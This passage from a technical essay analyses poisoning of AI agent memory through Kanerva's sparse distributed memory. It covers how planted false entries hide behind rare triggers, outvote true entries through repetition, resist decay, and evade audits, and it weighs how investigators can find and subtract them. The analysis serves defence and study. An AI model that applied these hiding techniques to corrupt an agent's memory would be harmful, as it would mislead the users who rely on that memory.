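An attacker could also write several entries that each look harmless but together produce a false entry that was never stored. Kanerva demonstrated a similar effect by storing nine noisy versions of a circle, drawn in 256 bits, with a fifth of the bits wrong in each. A query with a tenth noisy version returned a cleaner circle, and a second read returned an almost perfect one, although nobody had stored it. A scan of the poisoned memory would list the attacker's entries but not the false entry they produce. An investigator who already suspected that false entry could still find the others by correlation, because each would have a correlation of about 0.6 with it at the noise level Kanerva used.

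Even a complete list of entries doesn't show which one is false, because nothing in the counters distinguishes a false billing preference from a true one. The investigator has to judge the content, as with any other list of records. In such lists, false entries that read like ordinary information often get past filters.

### Only queries are possible

An injected item is hardest to find when the investigator can only send addresses to the memory and see the words it returns. A random query lies about 500 bits from the injected item's address and usually shares no location with it. The read-out pools stray copies of many different items, and the word it produces resembles none of them.

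Repeated reading can help if each item's own content serves as its address, because the investigator can then use each answer as the next query. According to *The Kanerva Machine* (2018), Kanerva proved that this process reduces the errors and converges to a stored item when the first query is close enough. The limit is the critical distance, where the answer is on average as far from the stored item as the query was. Beyond that distance, further reads are more likely to lead away from the item than towards it.

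*Sparse distributed memory* (Brogliato, Chada and Linhares, 2014) gives Kanerva's value of 209 bits for 10,000 items and a radius of 451. With a radius of 447, a similar calculation gives about 185 bits. Both values are probably too high, because the method treats all stray copies as independent, but copies of the same item always vote the same way. Correcting for this lowers the value for the sample memory to about 172 bits.

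The chance that a random query lands within even 185 bits of a given item is less than one in 10^90, so random probing is hopeless. Replaying legitimate queries also fails if the attacker has tied the entry to a rare trigger. All 10,000 legitimate addresses are then about 500 bits from the entry, and reading at each of them returns the right word, so the memory would appear healthy in an audit made up of ordinary requests.

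The reach of an item shrinks as the memory fills, falling to about 70 bits at 40,000 items in the sample memory. Brogliato and colleagues simulated a memory with a radius of 451 and were surprised to find a very small critical distance after 40,000 writes, since the theoretical capacity was nearly 100,000. They suspect that some locations fill sooner than others. The assumption of independent copies may explain much of the gap, because correcting it lowers the calculated critical distance at that load from about 95 bits to a few dozen.

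By contrast, writing an entry repeatedly increases its critical distance. In the simulations of Brogliato and colleagues, this distance grew sharply when they wrote the target twice instead of once, and grew more slowly after about six writes. For the sample memory, the calculated distance is about 260 bits after two writes and 360 after five. An attacker who repeats an entry to outvote a legitimate one therefore also makes it easier for someone asking about related subjects to find. A random query would still have less than a one in 10^17 chance of landing close enough.

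The radius matters too. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* calculates that for 64-bit addresses the best radius is 11 bits if queries are exact and 15 if the memory must tolerate as much noise as possible. Neither radius brings unrelated queries within range, since random 64-bit addresses differ in about 32 bits.

An investigator who can guess the subject of the entry has a much better chance of finding it. If the coding places related requests at nearby addresses, a query within about 170 bits of the trigger is close enough for repeated reading to lead to the entry. Seeing the sums before the memory turns them into bits also helps. Kanerva notes that a sum far from zero is stronger evidence for its bit. The sums are around 445 in absolute value at a stored address and mostly below 100 at a random one, so the investigator can tell at once whether a query is near a stored address.

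An investigator who has the sums and the hard addresses could in principle recover every counter by querying the memory. Each query gives one linear equation for the counters in each bit position, so a million independent queries would determine them all. The investigator could then peel the memory as before.

Blind probing would fail just as badly against an ordinary list of separate records if the list returned a record only when a query was close to its stored key. In either kind of memory, a rare trigger hides an entry because access is restricted, not because entries share storage locations.

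## Removing an entry and the damage to other items

If an investigator finds the false billing preference in an SDM and removes it, the damage to other items depends on the method of removal. One method causes no damage, so premise 4, which says that removing an item from shared storage harms unrelated items, does not always hold.

Numbers without a named source are calculated from Kanerva's formulas for the sample memory with 10,000 items, on the same assumptions as before, unless another load or a counter limit is mentioned.

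### Overwriting and subtraction

Writing the correct preference at the same address doesn't replace the false one, because an SDM only adds, as Kanerva points out. After one write, the two cancel wherever they differ. A second write gives the correct preference a two-to-one majority, so the memory returns it. But the false entry is still in all 445 locations, and a search for its content would find it.

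To remove it, the investigator reverses the original write:

C := C − y(Ax) ⊗ w

Subtracting one copy of the false word w from every location in the activation set of its address x changes 445,000 of the memory's billion counters. Each counter is a sum of everything written to it, so the subtraction leaves the memory exactly as it would have been if the attacker had never written the entry, no matter how full the memory is or how many items have arrived since. Other items are not damaged, and those that shared locations with the false entry benefit slightly. For example, the false entry had lowered the sums of a legitimate item 100 bits away from 445 to 341 in the positions where the two words differ, and removing it restores them to 445.

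Jawahar, Maggioni and colleagues (2026), in *Retention You Can Predict, Scope and Delete*, achieve the same property in a small designed store with a capacity of 8 to 64 items. After a deletion, the store is byte for byte identical to one that never held the item, because canonical placement gives each set of items a single possible layout. An SDM doesn't need canonical placement, since the order of its writes makes no difference.

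Subtraction requires the right address, the right word and the right number of writes. The number is easy to get by dividing the absolute value of the sums at the entry's address by the size of the activation set. These sums are about 445 in absolute value after one write and about 2,225 after five. Subtracting once too often leaves a copy of the word with every bit flipped.

Subtracting at the wrong address is more troublesome. If the address is 100 bits off, subtraction removes only 104 of the entry's 445 copies and writes 341 reversed copies into locations that never held it. A read at the true address still returns the false preference without error. The investigator can detect the failure by reading there again, because a successful deletion leaves only sums typical of an unused address, mostly below 100.

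An investigator who knows only the word can search for it by content and subtract it from the locations found. With 10,000 items stored, both the search and the deletion are almost perfect. With 96,000, a search with a cut-off strict enough to avoid false hits finds only half of the locations that hold the word. Subtracting the word from those locations leaves about 222 copies, and reading at the entry's address still returns about 93% of its bits correctly.

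### Subtracting what the memory returns

An investigator who knows the address but not the word can read at the address and subtract the result. This is the same as ordinary subtraction for every bit that is read correctly. If a bit is read incorrectly, however, the investigator subtracts the opposite of what the attacker wrote, which adds a second copy of the attacker's bit to all 445 locations.

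At 10,000 items, misreadings are so rare that the method is practically exact. At 96,000 items, it doubles the trace in one or two of the 1,000 bit positions and removes it from the rest. At 200,000 items, it doubles the trace in about 21 positions, but even then too few bits survive to form a readable entry. Repeating the procedure as a precaution would be a mistake, because the second read-out would be mostly noise and subtracting it would add another random item to the memory.

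The method fails when a legitimate item has the same address as the false one. If each was written once, noise determines the read-out in the positions where they differ. The investigator therefore removes the attacker's bit in about half of those positions and the legitimate bit in the other half. Afterwards, a read at the address returns the legitimate item with about half of the differing bits replaced by the attacker's.

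### Erasing the locations

A less selective method, which also requires only the address, is to reset every counter in the activation set to zero. This removes the false entry regardless of its content or how many times the attacker wrote it, but it also erases everything else stored in those locations.

Removing an entry does little damage to most other items. An unrelated item loses 0.2 of its 445 copies on average, and few lose more than one. Premise 4 is literally true here, but the damage is too small to change a single bit.

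Erasing an entry does more damage to items at nearby addresses. The table gives the expected effect on a legitimate item at various distances from the erased entry. Before the erasure, the signal-to-noise ratio is 8.4 when the memory holds 10,000 items, and a read-out has 1.7 wrong bits when the memory holds 96,000.

| Distance from the erased entry | Copies lost, out of 445 | Signal-to-noise ratio afterwards, 10,000 items | Wrong bits in 1,000 afterwards, 96,000 items |
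|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 183 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 104 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 33 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| unrelated | 0.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 |

The ratio falls less steeply than the number of copies, because the erased locations also stop contributing noise. At 10,000 items, even a neighbour at a distance of 50 is read out without errors. At full load the read-out contains errors, but an item with ten wrong bits in a thousand is still recognisable. Only an item at the same address as the false one is lost completely.

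Erasing a false entry can even repair a legitimate item stored nearby. Writing a false entry five times at a distance of 100 from the legitimate item lowers that item's mean sum in the disputed positions to −75. Erasing the entry raises the sum to 341, and subtraction would restore the full 445. Either method makes the legitimate item readable again.

### Crowded neighbourhoods and bulk deletion

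The damage accumulates as an investigator erases more entries. Erasing 1,000 random items out of 10,000 also wipes 36% of the copies of each remaining item. The last column of the next table is for a query that differs from the stored address in 100 bits, which is closer to ordinary use than an exact match.

| Items erased, out of 10,000 | Copies left per remaining item | Signal-to-noise ratio, exact address | Wrong bits in 1,000, address 100 bits off |
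|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 445 | 8.4 | 18 |
| 100 | 426 | 8.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 7.2 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 183 | 6.1 | 59 |
| 5,000 | 48 | 3.8 | about 150 |

Even after half the items are erased, the others remain readable at their exact addresses. The memory loses its tolerance for inexact queries first. Subtracting the same 5,000 items would instead raise the ratio from 8.4 to 11, because the remaining items would keep all their copies and have less cross-talk.

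Clustering makes bulk erasure more destructive. If the 10,000 items occupied only a third of the hard locations, as text might, erasing 1,000 of them would leave each remaining item with about 117 copies instead of 285. A read at an exact address would then return two or three wrong bits.

The worst case is a group of false entries placed around one legitimate item. Suppose each false entry differs from the true billing preference in 100 random bits. Erasing five of them leaves about 135 copies of the true preference, which is more than enough to recall it. Erasing ten leaves about 49, and erasing twenty leaves about 8, so few that more than a tenth of the recalled bits are wrong. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding an important entry with false ones so that the clean-up damages it. Subtracting the false entries instead of erasing them avoids this damage, and an investigator who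 has a copy of the true preference can repair it by writing it again afterwards.

### Counters that reach their limits

Exact subtraction depends on counters that never stop counting, but those in Kanerva's example ignore any step beyond ±15.

Suppose an attacker writes the same entry twenty times and the investigator then subtracts it twenty times. The table tracks four counters in positions where the attacker's bit is +1. The counters differ in what they held from other items before the attack.

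| Value before the attack | After 20 writes | After 20 subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +15 | −5 |
| 0 | +15 | −5 |
| −3 | +15 | −5 |
| −6 | +14 | −6 |

Only the last counter returns to its original value. The others all end at −5, so nobody can tell from them what they held before. With 10,000 items in the memory, more than 99% of the counters in the activation set would end this way. The clean-up therefore replaces the contributions of other items in each location with five reversed copies of the false entry.

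For an unrelated item, this still affects only 0.2 locations on average. But a legitimate item only 100 bits from the false entry loses its 104 shared copies and gets 520 reversed votes in their place. In the positions where it agreed with the false entry, its mean sum is 341 − 520, or −179, so the bits flip. If the attacker had copied the true preference and changed 50 bits, a read at the true preference's address would have returned about 50 wrong bits before the clean-up and about 950 after it.

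The attacker's writes pushed the counters to their limit and destroyed the other items' contributions, and no operation on the counters can recover those contributions. The investigator would do better to set the 445 locations to zero, which leaves the neighbour with 341 intact copies, and then rewrite any affected items from a log. Restoring a backup from before the attack would be better still.

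In a lightly loaded memory, counters saturate only after many repeated writes. When an entry is written ten times and subtracted ten times, only about 0.5% of the counters in the activation set lose anything, and with five of each the loss is negligible. An attacker can therefore use five writes to outvote a neighbour at a distance of 100 without making the entry hard to subtract. At 96,000 items the counters already hold larger values, and five writes would push about 5% of them past the limit.

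Larger counters make the problem rarer. A patent on the design, *Method and apparatus for a sparse distributed memory system*, describes eight-bit counters, with a range of ±127, as sufficient for many applications. An attacker would need more than a hundred writes to saturate these counters.

Memories with one-bit storage are at the other extreme. James Albus and David Marr both modelled the cerebellum as an associative memory. Kanerva repeats Albus's observation that if the one-bit counters in Marr's model can only go from 0 to 1, they all eventually reach 1 and the memory loses everything. Deletion is difficult long before that, because a single bit can't record how many items depend on it.

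In *Associative Memories Based on Multiple-Valued Sparse Clustered Networks*, Jarollahi, Onizawa and colleagues (2014) study a different associative memory from Kanerva's, in which connections are either present or absent. They report that deleting or updating items greatly increased the errors in recalling others. Giving the connections more than two possible values reduced the error rate about tenfold in a sample network with 60% of its contents deleted.

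### When a write depends on earlier items

Subtraction is also no longer exact if the memory adjusts each write to what is already there. Kanerva describes such a rule from Albus's model. Before storing a value, the memory reads at the address and compares the result with the desired output. It writes nothing if the error is acceptable, and otherwise changes the active counters by just enough to reduce the error.

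Under this rule, a legitimate item written after the false one may depend on it. Suppose the two addresses are 100 bits apart and the target sum in each position is 445. Where the two items agree, the false entry already supplies 104, so the memory adds only 341. Removing the false entry later leaves the legitimate item with 341 in those positions. If the earlier items already produce an acceptable answer, the memory never writes the legitimate item, and deleting one of them may mean that it can no longer be read correctly.

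Error correction is one of the remedies for clustered data, and Kanerva mentions that Joglekar and Danforth used it in experiments with SDMs. A designer who adopts it to improve recall loses the guarantee that one subtraction undoes one write.

Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, studied a memory that calculates its weights jointly. It fits a boundary around its keys and uses the resulting coefficients to weight their values. If a key's coefficient is exactly zero, removing it leaves the current read-out unchanged. But in an example with three keys, the removed key would have gained a non-zero weight after a later addition, so deleting it changed what the memory would later compute.

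Removing a key with a positive weight requires an update that approximates refitting the memory without it. The results were usually close to a full refit, but differed more when similar keys had different values, as they would if a false preference were stored beside a true one. In longer chains of deletions and additions, the first version completed only 66 of 80 runs because of numerical failures. With checks and rescue procedures added, Ramesh completed all 5,120 scheduled operations, and the largest read-out error was about 0.5% of the range of the retained values.

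### Subtraction in a working model

Few experiments have tested deletion by subtraction in a memory attached to a language model. In the clearest one, reported in *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) added an associative memory to a small model that processes text one byte at a time.

The memory is holographic. It uses an operation called circular convolution to combine each key with its value into a single vector of 2,048 numbers, then adds all these vectors into one. It has no hard locations, so every fact shares all 2,048 numbers with every other fact. If sharing alone made clean removal impossible, removal should fail here.

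Fountzoulas hid five facts in random filler text. Each fact was a six-byte key and a six-byte value, and the model had to produce the value when given the key. To erase a fact, Fountzoulas recomputed its contribution from the original stretch of text and subtracted it from the memory vector. The model had trained on texts of up to 512 bytes, and the tests used texts of 512 and 2,048 bytes.

| Text length | Recall before erasure | Erased fact | Four other facts | Erased fact, memory read alone |
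|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% | 2.6% |

Guessing would score 3.8%, so recall of the erased fact fell to chance. The last column shows recall from the memory alone, to check whether the fact was still stored there and the rest of the model merely overrode it. This recall was also at chance, which suggests the information was gone. The other four facts scored slightly higher than the average before erasure, as expected if removing a fact also removes its cross-talk.

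Fountzoulas used the same subtraction to trace answers to their sources. For each byte the model produced, the test removed the stored facts one at a time and measured how far the model's score for that byte fell. The fact whose removal caused the largest drop counted as the source. For value bytes that the model got right, this method identified the correct fact every time, at both lengths. Without its memory, the model would have failed to produce about 95% of those bytes.

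An SDM allows the same kind of attribution by simple arithmetic. Removing an item changes each sum in a read-out by exactly the number of storage locations that both the item and the query activate. An investigator with a log of the writes could calculate how many votes each item contributed to a harmful answer without altering the memory.

The experimental conditions were very different from those in a poisoned agent. The models had between 0.2 and 3.4 million parameters, and each text contained only five planted facts. The experimenter knew where the facts were and had the original text to subtract. Nobody tried to defeat the method by repeating a fact, disguising it or spreading it over several entries. The attribution test involved choosing among known candidates and covered only correct answers. The memory also helped little when Fountzoulas attached it to a model that works with whole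 words. Fountzoulas has filed a provisional patent application for the mechanism.

Removing an entry is also harder in the holographic memory than in an SDM when an investigator knows the key but not the value. In an SDM, the investigator can still erase the 445 locations and leave the rest of the memory alone. Fountzoulas notes that in the holographic design, erasing whatever is stored under one key slightly weakens everything. The keys have equal strength at every frequency, so unbinding the memory with a key only rearranges its contents. Binding the result with the same key gives back the whole memory, and subtracting a fraction of that shrinks every fact equally. In this design, premise 4 is therefore true of erasure by key but false of subtraction with key and value.

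### Letting memories fade

Letting old entries fade might avoid the need for targeted deletion. Ramamurthy and colleagues tried this in their SDM for software agents, reducing the counters at regular intervals and taking proportionally more from those with low values. They compared two decay rules. In one, the decay rate drops steeply as the counter value rises, and in the other it stays high for longer before levelling off.

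In the experimenters' sets of six related episodes, those written only a few times were gone after one or two rounds of decay. In one printed example with the first rule, the memory still returned an episode for four of the six cues after four rounds, but two of the four were wrong. The cues for the third and fifth episodes returned the fourth and sixth. After eight rounds, only the episode written most often remained.

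In a further comparison, Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote one episode from each of three sets repeatedly (120, 100 and 95 times) and tracked recall over 15 rounds. Under the second rule, these three episodes faded extremely slowly, while those written less often disappeared within the first few rounds. The researchers wanted this behaviour because they assumed that an agent rehearses what is important.

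An attacker can also rehearse a false entry to protect it from decay. If a false preference enters the memory from a hundred emails or web pages, and the owner mentions the true one once, decay removes the true one first. Reducing all counters by the same percentage would not favour the repeated entry, but it wouldn't help either, because the sign of every sum would stay the same.

Decay also interferes with later subtraction. Once the counters have shrunk, the false entry contributes less than a full vote to each, so subtracting the original word removes too much and leaves a reversed trace. If every counter decays by the same percentage, the investigator can scale the subtraction to match. Under the rules that Ramamurthy and colleagues used, the loss at each counter depends on its total, including what other items contributed, so the investigator can't work out the right amount from the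 entry alone.

Current agents nonetheless usually forget by decay, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). They typically give little-used records a lower weight in retrieval, but the survey points out that these records are still present and that the right query will retrieve them. A poisoned entry with a rare trigger could therefore stay dormant for months and still work when the trigger appeared.

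### Unlearning in Hopfield networks

*‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) introduced a procedure called unlearning for the Hopfield network, an associative memory that recalls an item by letting its units settle into a stable state. The procedure is not meant to delete a chosen item. Besides the stored memories, such a network has spurious ones, which are stable states that nobody stored. In the paper's example, a network that has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may also recall "Walter, grey".

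Their unlearning procedure starts the network in a random state, lets it settle, and then slightly weakens the state it reaches. They repeated this up to about 200 times in a network of 32 units with five stored memories. The spurious states became harder to reach, and the stored memories became closer to equally easy to reach. At first, random starting states led to the easiest memory about three times as often as to the hardest. By the end, they led to it only 1.4 times as often. Too much unlearning also destroys the stored memories.

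In a network of this type, a poisoned entry is stored like any other memory. If the attacker had repeated the entry, unlearning might reduce its advantage, because the network would reach it more often from random starts and so weaken it more. Unlearning would not remove the entry without damaging the others.

*Dreaming neural networks* (Fachechi, Agliari and Barra, 2018) describes a later version of unlearning that removes spurious states and also reinforces the stored patterns. This raised the network's capacity from about 0.14 patterns per unit to the theoretical limit of 1. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) analyses a variant that estimates the unwanted correlations without waiting for the network to settle, and also reports better retrieval of stored patterns. Both methods would make a false billing preference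 easier to recall if it were one of those patterns.

Unlearning is more relevant against an attacker who stores several harmless-looking entries that combine into a false one. The combination is a state that nobody stored, like "Walter, grey", and weakening such states might suppress it without changing the entries that produced it. But unlearning can't distinguish harmful combinations from useful ones. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes networks that form new stable states near unseen examples of the same kind as the stored ones, which is a form of generalisation.

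To delete a chosen pattern from a Hopfield network, an investigator would instead reverse the step that stored it. The basic model stores a pattern by adding the product of each pair of units' values to the connection between them, so subtracting those products removes the pattern exactly, as in an SDM.

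## How far agent memories resemble Kanerva's model

Premise 5 is that the memories of AI agents work like an SDM, which combines items both when it writes and when it reads. An agent's memory might do only one of these. Only combining items during writing can make an entry hard to pick out for an investigator with access to the store.

### Ordinary computer memory as a special case

Kanerva points out that an SDM is an ordinary computer memory when its hard locations include every possible address, its activation radius is zero, and each counter holds a single bit. Each read or write then activates only the location at its own address, so there is no cross-talk between addresses, even when the memory is full. A one-bit counter cannot keep a running total, so each new word written to an address replaces the old one.

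These settings are practical only when addresses are short. About a million locations cover every possible 20-bit address. Kanerva's sample memory has about as many locations but 1,000-bit addresses, so at radius zero almost no address would match a location. Its wide radius makes up for this by letting each address use nearby locations, which it shares with other addresses.

Many record stores also have long addresses, but they keep entries separate by creating a new place for each one. In a vector database, an entry's address is its embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that encodes its meaning. A store with 500 entries has 500 places with one entry in each, so writing to it works as it does in ordinary computer memory.

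Reading differs from writing because a request rarely has exactly the same embedding as a stored entry. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the software ranks entries by how similar their embeddings are to the request's and puts the top K into the prompt. Kanerva mentions SDMs that write within a small radius and read within a larger one, and a record store is an extreme case of this design.

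However, a record store does not add its entries together. If it combined three unrelated words by taking the majority value of each bit, the result would differ from the target in a quarter of the positions. An SDM can sum its entries because it reads back hundreds of copies of the target. A record store has only one copy of each entry, and it passes the three texts to the model separately and intact.

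### Five kinds of agent memory

The simplest agent memory is a text file, often named something like MEMORY.md. *Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) states that Anthropic's Claude Memory uses such files, while ChatGPT Memory stores short entries with timestamps.

Mem0 is a vector store in which a language model manages the entries. *GASim* (2026) summarises the process as extracting facts from a conversation, comparing them with similar records, and then adding, updating, deleting or doing nothing. An update can therefore replace a true billing preference with a false one, whereas an SDM would keep both in its sums.

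*A-MEM* (2025) introduced a memory made of linked notes, each with keywords, tags and a description of its context. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that adding a note in the released code can also change the context and tags of neighbouring notes. The system finds notes by embedding and then follows their links.

Graphiti, the engine behind the memory service Zep, builds a knowledge graph in which nodes stand for people or things and edges for facts about them. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes three levels in the graph: the original messages, the extracted entities and facts, and summaries of clusters. Each fact carries the dates when it became true and stopped being true. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that a search can therefore correctly find where a user lived in February even after the user has moved.

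Letta is a platform based on MemGPT, which divides memory into tiers. A few blocks of core memory in the prompt hold text about the user and the agent's persona. The other tiers are a searchable database of all past messages and a vector-indexed archive, both outside the prompt, and the agent moves material between tiers by calling functions (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026).

| Memory | Is a write spread over shared places? | Is a read pooled over several entries? | Can someone list the entries? | What does "delete" do? |
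|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDM | Yes, about 445 locations in the sample memory | Yes, by adding counters | Yes by peeling, up to about 20,800 items in the sample memory | Subtracts the word or erases its locations |
| Text file (MEMORY.md) | No | Yes, if the whole file goes into the prompt | Yes | Removes the text |
| Vector store (Mem0) | No, but an update can rewrite a similar record | Yes, the nearest entries | Yes | Removes the record |
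| Linked notes (A-MEM) | Partly, since a write can alter neighbouring notes | Yes, the nearest notes and those linked to them | Yes | Removes the note but not the changes it caused in others |
| Knowledge graph (Graphiti, Zep) | Partly, since facts share nodes and summaries | Yes, facts found by search and by following edges | Yes | A newer fact closes the old one, which stays as history; erasing it is a separate step |
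| Tiered memory (Letta) | No | Yes, core blocks and search results | Yes | Removes text from one tier; copies in other tiers stay |

For text files, linked notes and tiered memories, the last column is an inference from how the stores work, not a published test result.

None of the five agent memories adds entries into shared counters. A-MEM comes closest, because one write can alter several notes, and deleting the new note does not restore them. The same problem arises in an SDM that adjusts each write to what is already stored. But A-MEM's altered notes remain separate pieces of text, so an investigator with an earlier copy can compare them line by line. In a knowledge graph, two facts about the owner share the owner's node, but each has its own edge. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep as keeping successive states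 as versions that a query can still reach. A false preference may therefore remain in the graph by design after the owner corrects it.

An entry can also be spread over several places that it shares with no other entry. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 1,227 poisoning cases on three simplified stores with ten language models. One store kept each message whole, another split messages into separate facts, and the third kept messages along with notes and summaries. On average, the poison produced the attacker's answer in 68% of cases with whole messages, 57% with separate facts, and 63% with notes and summaries. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower figure for separate facts to the splitting, since a search may return only the fragment worded most like the request.

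The experimenters also deleted the poisoned records from the store, searched again and had the model answer again. Between 90% and 96% of the answers that had followed the attacker became correct. This shows that in these stores a poisoned entry can be removed as a unit and that the remaining records can still support a correct answer. The experiment didn't test whether poisoned entries can be found, because the experimenters already knew which records to delete.

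### Attention as an SDM read

Entries that are separate in the store may still mix once they are in the prompt. Large language models are usually transformers, which use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. Each earlier position i has a key k and a value v, both vectors, and the current position has a query q. Attention returns a weighted average of the values:

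output = Σ exp(β kᵢ·q) vᵢ / Σ exp(β kᵢ·q)

The number β controls how strongly the average favours the keys most similar to the query.

An SDM read is also a weighted sum, with overlaps as the weights. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Trenton Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan showed that the overlap falls almost exponentially with distance. The overlaps calculated earlier for the sample memory fit this fairly well, since each additional 100 bits of distance, up to 400, divides the overlap by roughly three to five. Attention weights also fall exponentially as similarity decreases, so the two operations weight their contents in nearly the same way.

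The result requires vectors of unit length, which standard transformers only approximate, and a β that fits the SDM's activation radius. The match is best for the nearest items, which carry most of the weight. The reference values for β also assume random patterns, but a trained model's patterns are far from random.

Bricken and Pehlevan tested whether trained models meet the conditions by examining translation models that normalise their queries and keys. These models had learned β values between 10 and 25, which lie between the best settings for an SDM with exact queries and for one with noisy queries. They had to infer β indirectly for GPT-2, an early language model, and the results largely agreed.

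In an invented example, the false billing preference has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and the true one has 0.75. With β between 10 and 25, the false entry gets 1.6 to 3.5 times the weight of the true one. An unrelated entry with a similarity of zero gets less than a thousandth of the weight of either. The formula can't predict which preference a real model will follow, because attention in a real model works on tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole entries and repeats over successive layers.

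Retrieved entries can thus interfere with one another inside the prompt much as items do in an SDM read. But the result concerns only reading. An SDM adds its items together before a query arrives, whereas attention keeps a separate key and value for each position and combines them only for the current output. Bricken and Pehlevan note that attention works on "ephemeral patterns" from the current text, unlike the persistent contents of an SDM. Mixing entries in the prompt does not alter the memory store, so if the software leaves the false entry out next time, it contributes nothing to that calculation. This does not apply to memories held in a model's weights.

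Many similar entries in a prompt can severely interfere with recall. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a fact to recall along with a growing number of competing facts. Recall was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competitors and close to zero with more than 200. An agent that retrieves three entries at a time is far below that range, but one that copies a long memory file into every prompt could come closer to it.

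*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* uses "interference" more broadly, for any case in which relationships among memories change which one determines the decision. An old address and a new one can interfere in this sense even if the model reads both perfectly, because it still has to judge which one applies, a step that an SDM doesn't have.

### Competition for a place in the prompt

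Entries can interfere with each other in the prompt only if the search returns them. If it returns three, the fourth best has no influence on the answer, however relevant it is. Competition for these places also gets worse as the store fills with similar entries, so it can look like cross-talk.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) spread 1,000 facts over 30 simulated days and measured how recall fell with age. The stored embeddings stayed intact throughout, but the search gave older facts a lower weight. Without competing entries, recall hardly fell. With 10,000 competing entries and the same weighting, it fell approximately as age to the power of −0.46, close to the curve for human forgetting.

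Similar competitors did the most damage. With one widely used embedding model, retrieval failed completely once each target had 20 or more competitors from the same article. The researchers attribute this to the embeddings varying mainly along about 16 directions, although each contains hundreds of numbers. The calculated similarity between two random vectors in 16 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.25, compared with 0.03 for Kanerva's 1,000-bit addresses. Unrelated entries are therefore much more likely to have similar embeddings than unrelated items in an SDM are to have similar addresses. The size of this difference is uncertain because *The Price of Meaning*, by the same group, also reports an estimate of 158 dimensions, which would give 0.08.

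Zahn and colleagues compared three ways of retrieving 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, each stored separately. Looking up a fact by an exact key, made from its subject and the type of fact, always found the right one. Searching by embedding found it in 45.7% of cases. A modern Hopfield network, which reads its patterns as an attention-style weighted average, scored close to zero. Since the facts were stored separately, these errors came from retrieval. If the facts had mixed in storage, changing the search method could not have fully separated them.

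Exact keys are hard to use with ordinary language, because a model may record the same preference as "likes Python" one day and "prefers Python" the next. Keyword search has a similar weakness. In *The Price of Meaning*, a file store with keyword search showed no forgetting from competition, but it agreed with a search by meaning for only 15.5% of queries.

### Poisoned entries in a longer history

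The same competition can push out a poisoned entry. Gao and colleagues tested this on Mem0 and MemGPT with two models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. They placed the poison among 50, 200 or 500 historical records, about a tenth of which came from the same field of work as the poisoned case. They excluded near-duplicates and let each system extract and update memories as usual.

Lengthening the history from 50 to 500 records lowered the share of answers that followed the attacker by 11 to 25 percentage points, but 39–44% still did. Accuracy on tasks without poison also fell, by 1.4 to 7.6 points. Gao and colleagues suggest "retrieval dilution" as the cause, in which additional records displace both poisoned and useful ones.

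The search method made about as much difference as the length of the history. The main results for Mem0 come from a hybrid search that merges a keyword ranking with an embedding ranking. Gao and colleagues also tried embeddings alone, again retrieving three memories per search. The table shows the share of answers that followed the attacker, calculated from their results for each attack type and weighted by the number of cases.

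| Records in Mem0 | Qwen3-32B, hybrid | Qwen3-32B, embeddings only | GPT-5, hybrid | GPT-5, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 38% | 68% | 39% |
| 200 | 52% | 28% | 55% | 30% |
| 500 | 39% | 21% | 43% | 21% |

Embeddings alone also gave better accuracy on clean tasks in all six settings. A search that protects entries from competition also protects poisoned ones, and keyword search may have helped them because their wording often resembles the requests that trigger them.

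Kanerva's formulas would not predict this kind of decline. In the sample memory, going from 50 to 500 items lowers the signal-to-noise ratio only from 20.8 to 18.7, and recall is perfect at both sizes. In an SDM small enough for 500 items to cause errors, cross-talk would corrupt individual bits of the false entry rather than restore the true one.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, answers changed mostly from wrong to right. With hybrid search on Mem0, the share of correct answers in poisoned runs rose from 25% to 45% for Qwen3-32B and from 27% to 41% for GPT-5, calculated from the same results. Ambiguous and unclear answers also rose, from 12% to 16% for Qwen3-32B and from 6% to 16% for GPT-5. Mixing in the prompt could explain some of these, but so could the loss of a useful record.

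A simple model of competition fits better. *The Price of Meaning* gives the chance that a search still finds an entry after n new ones arrive as exp(−μn), where μ is the probability that a new entry lands close enough to displace it. The decline on Mem0 with hybrid search corresponds to a μ of about 0.001, meaning that about one new record in a thousand lands that close. If only records from the same field compete, the figure is about one in a hundred. These estimates are rough because the formula ignores that a search can return three entries.

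Attacks that depended on several harmless-looking records showed the same pattern. With embeddings alone, their success rate fell from 31% to 12% for Qwen3-32B and from 38% to 8% for GPT-5 as the history grew from 50 to 500 records. Such an attack needs all its fragments in the prompt, so it can fail if even one is left out. In a separate test with the simplified stores, these attacks gained the most when the search returned more records.

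The evidence for dilution is still indirect. The results for long histories do not show how often the search returned the poison. A fuller store could also have changed what Mem0 wrote, because Mem0 compares new facts with existing records before storing them. But neither explanation involves adding entries together as an SDM does.

A displaced entry also remains intact. If the false billing preference ranks fourth for one request, it has no effect on that answer, but a slightly different request may bring it back into the top three. Anyone who can open the store can still read the entry, whether the store holds 50 records or 500.

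## Memories held in weights or hidden states

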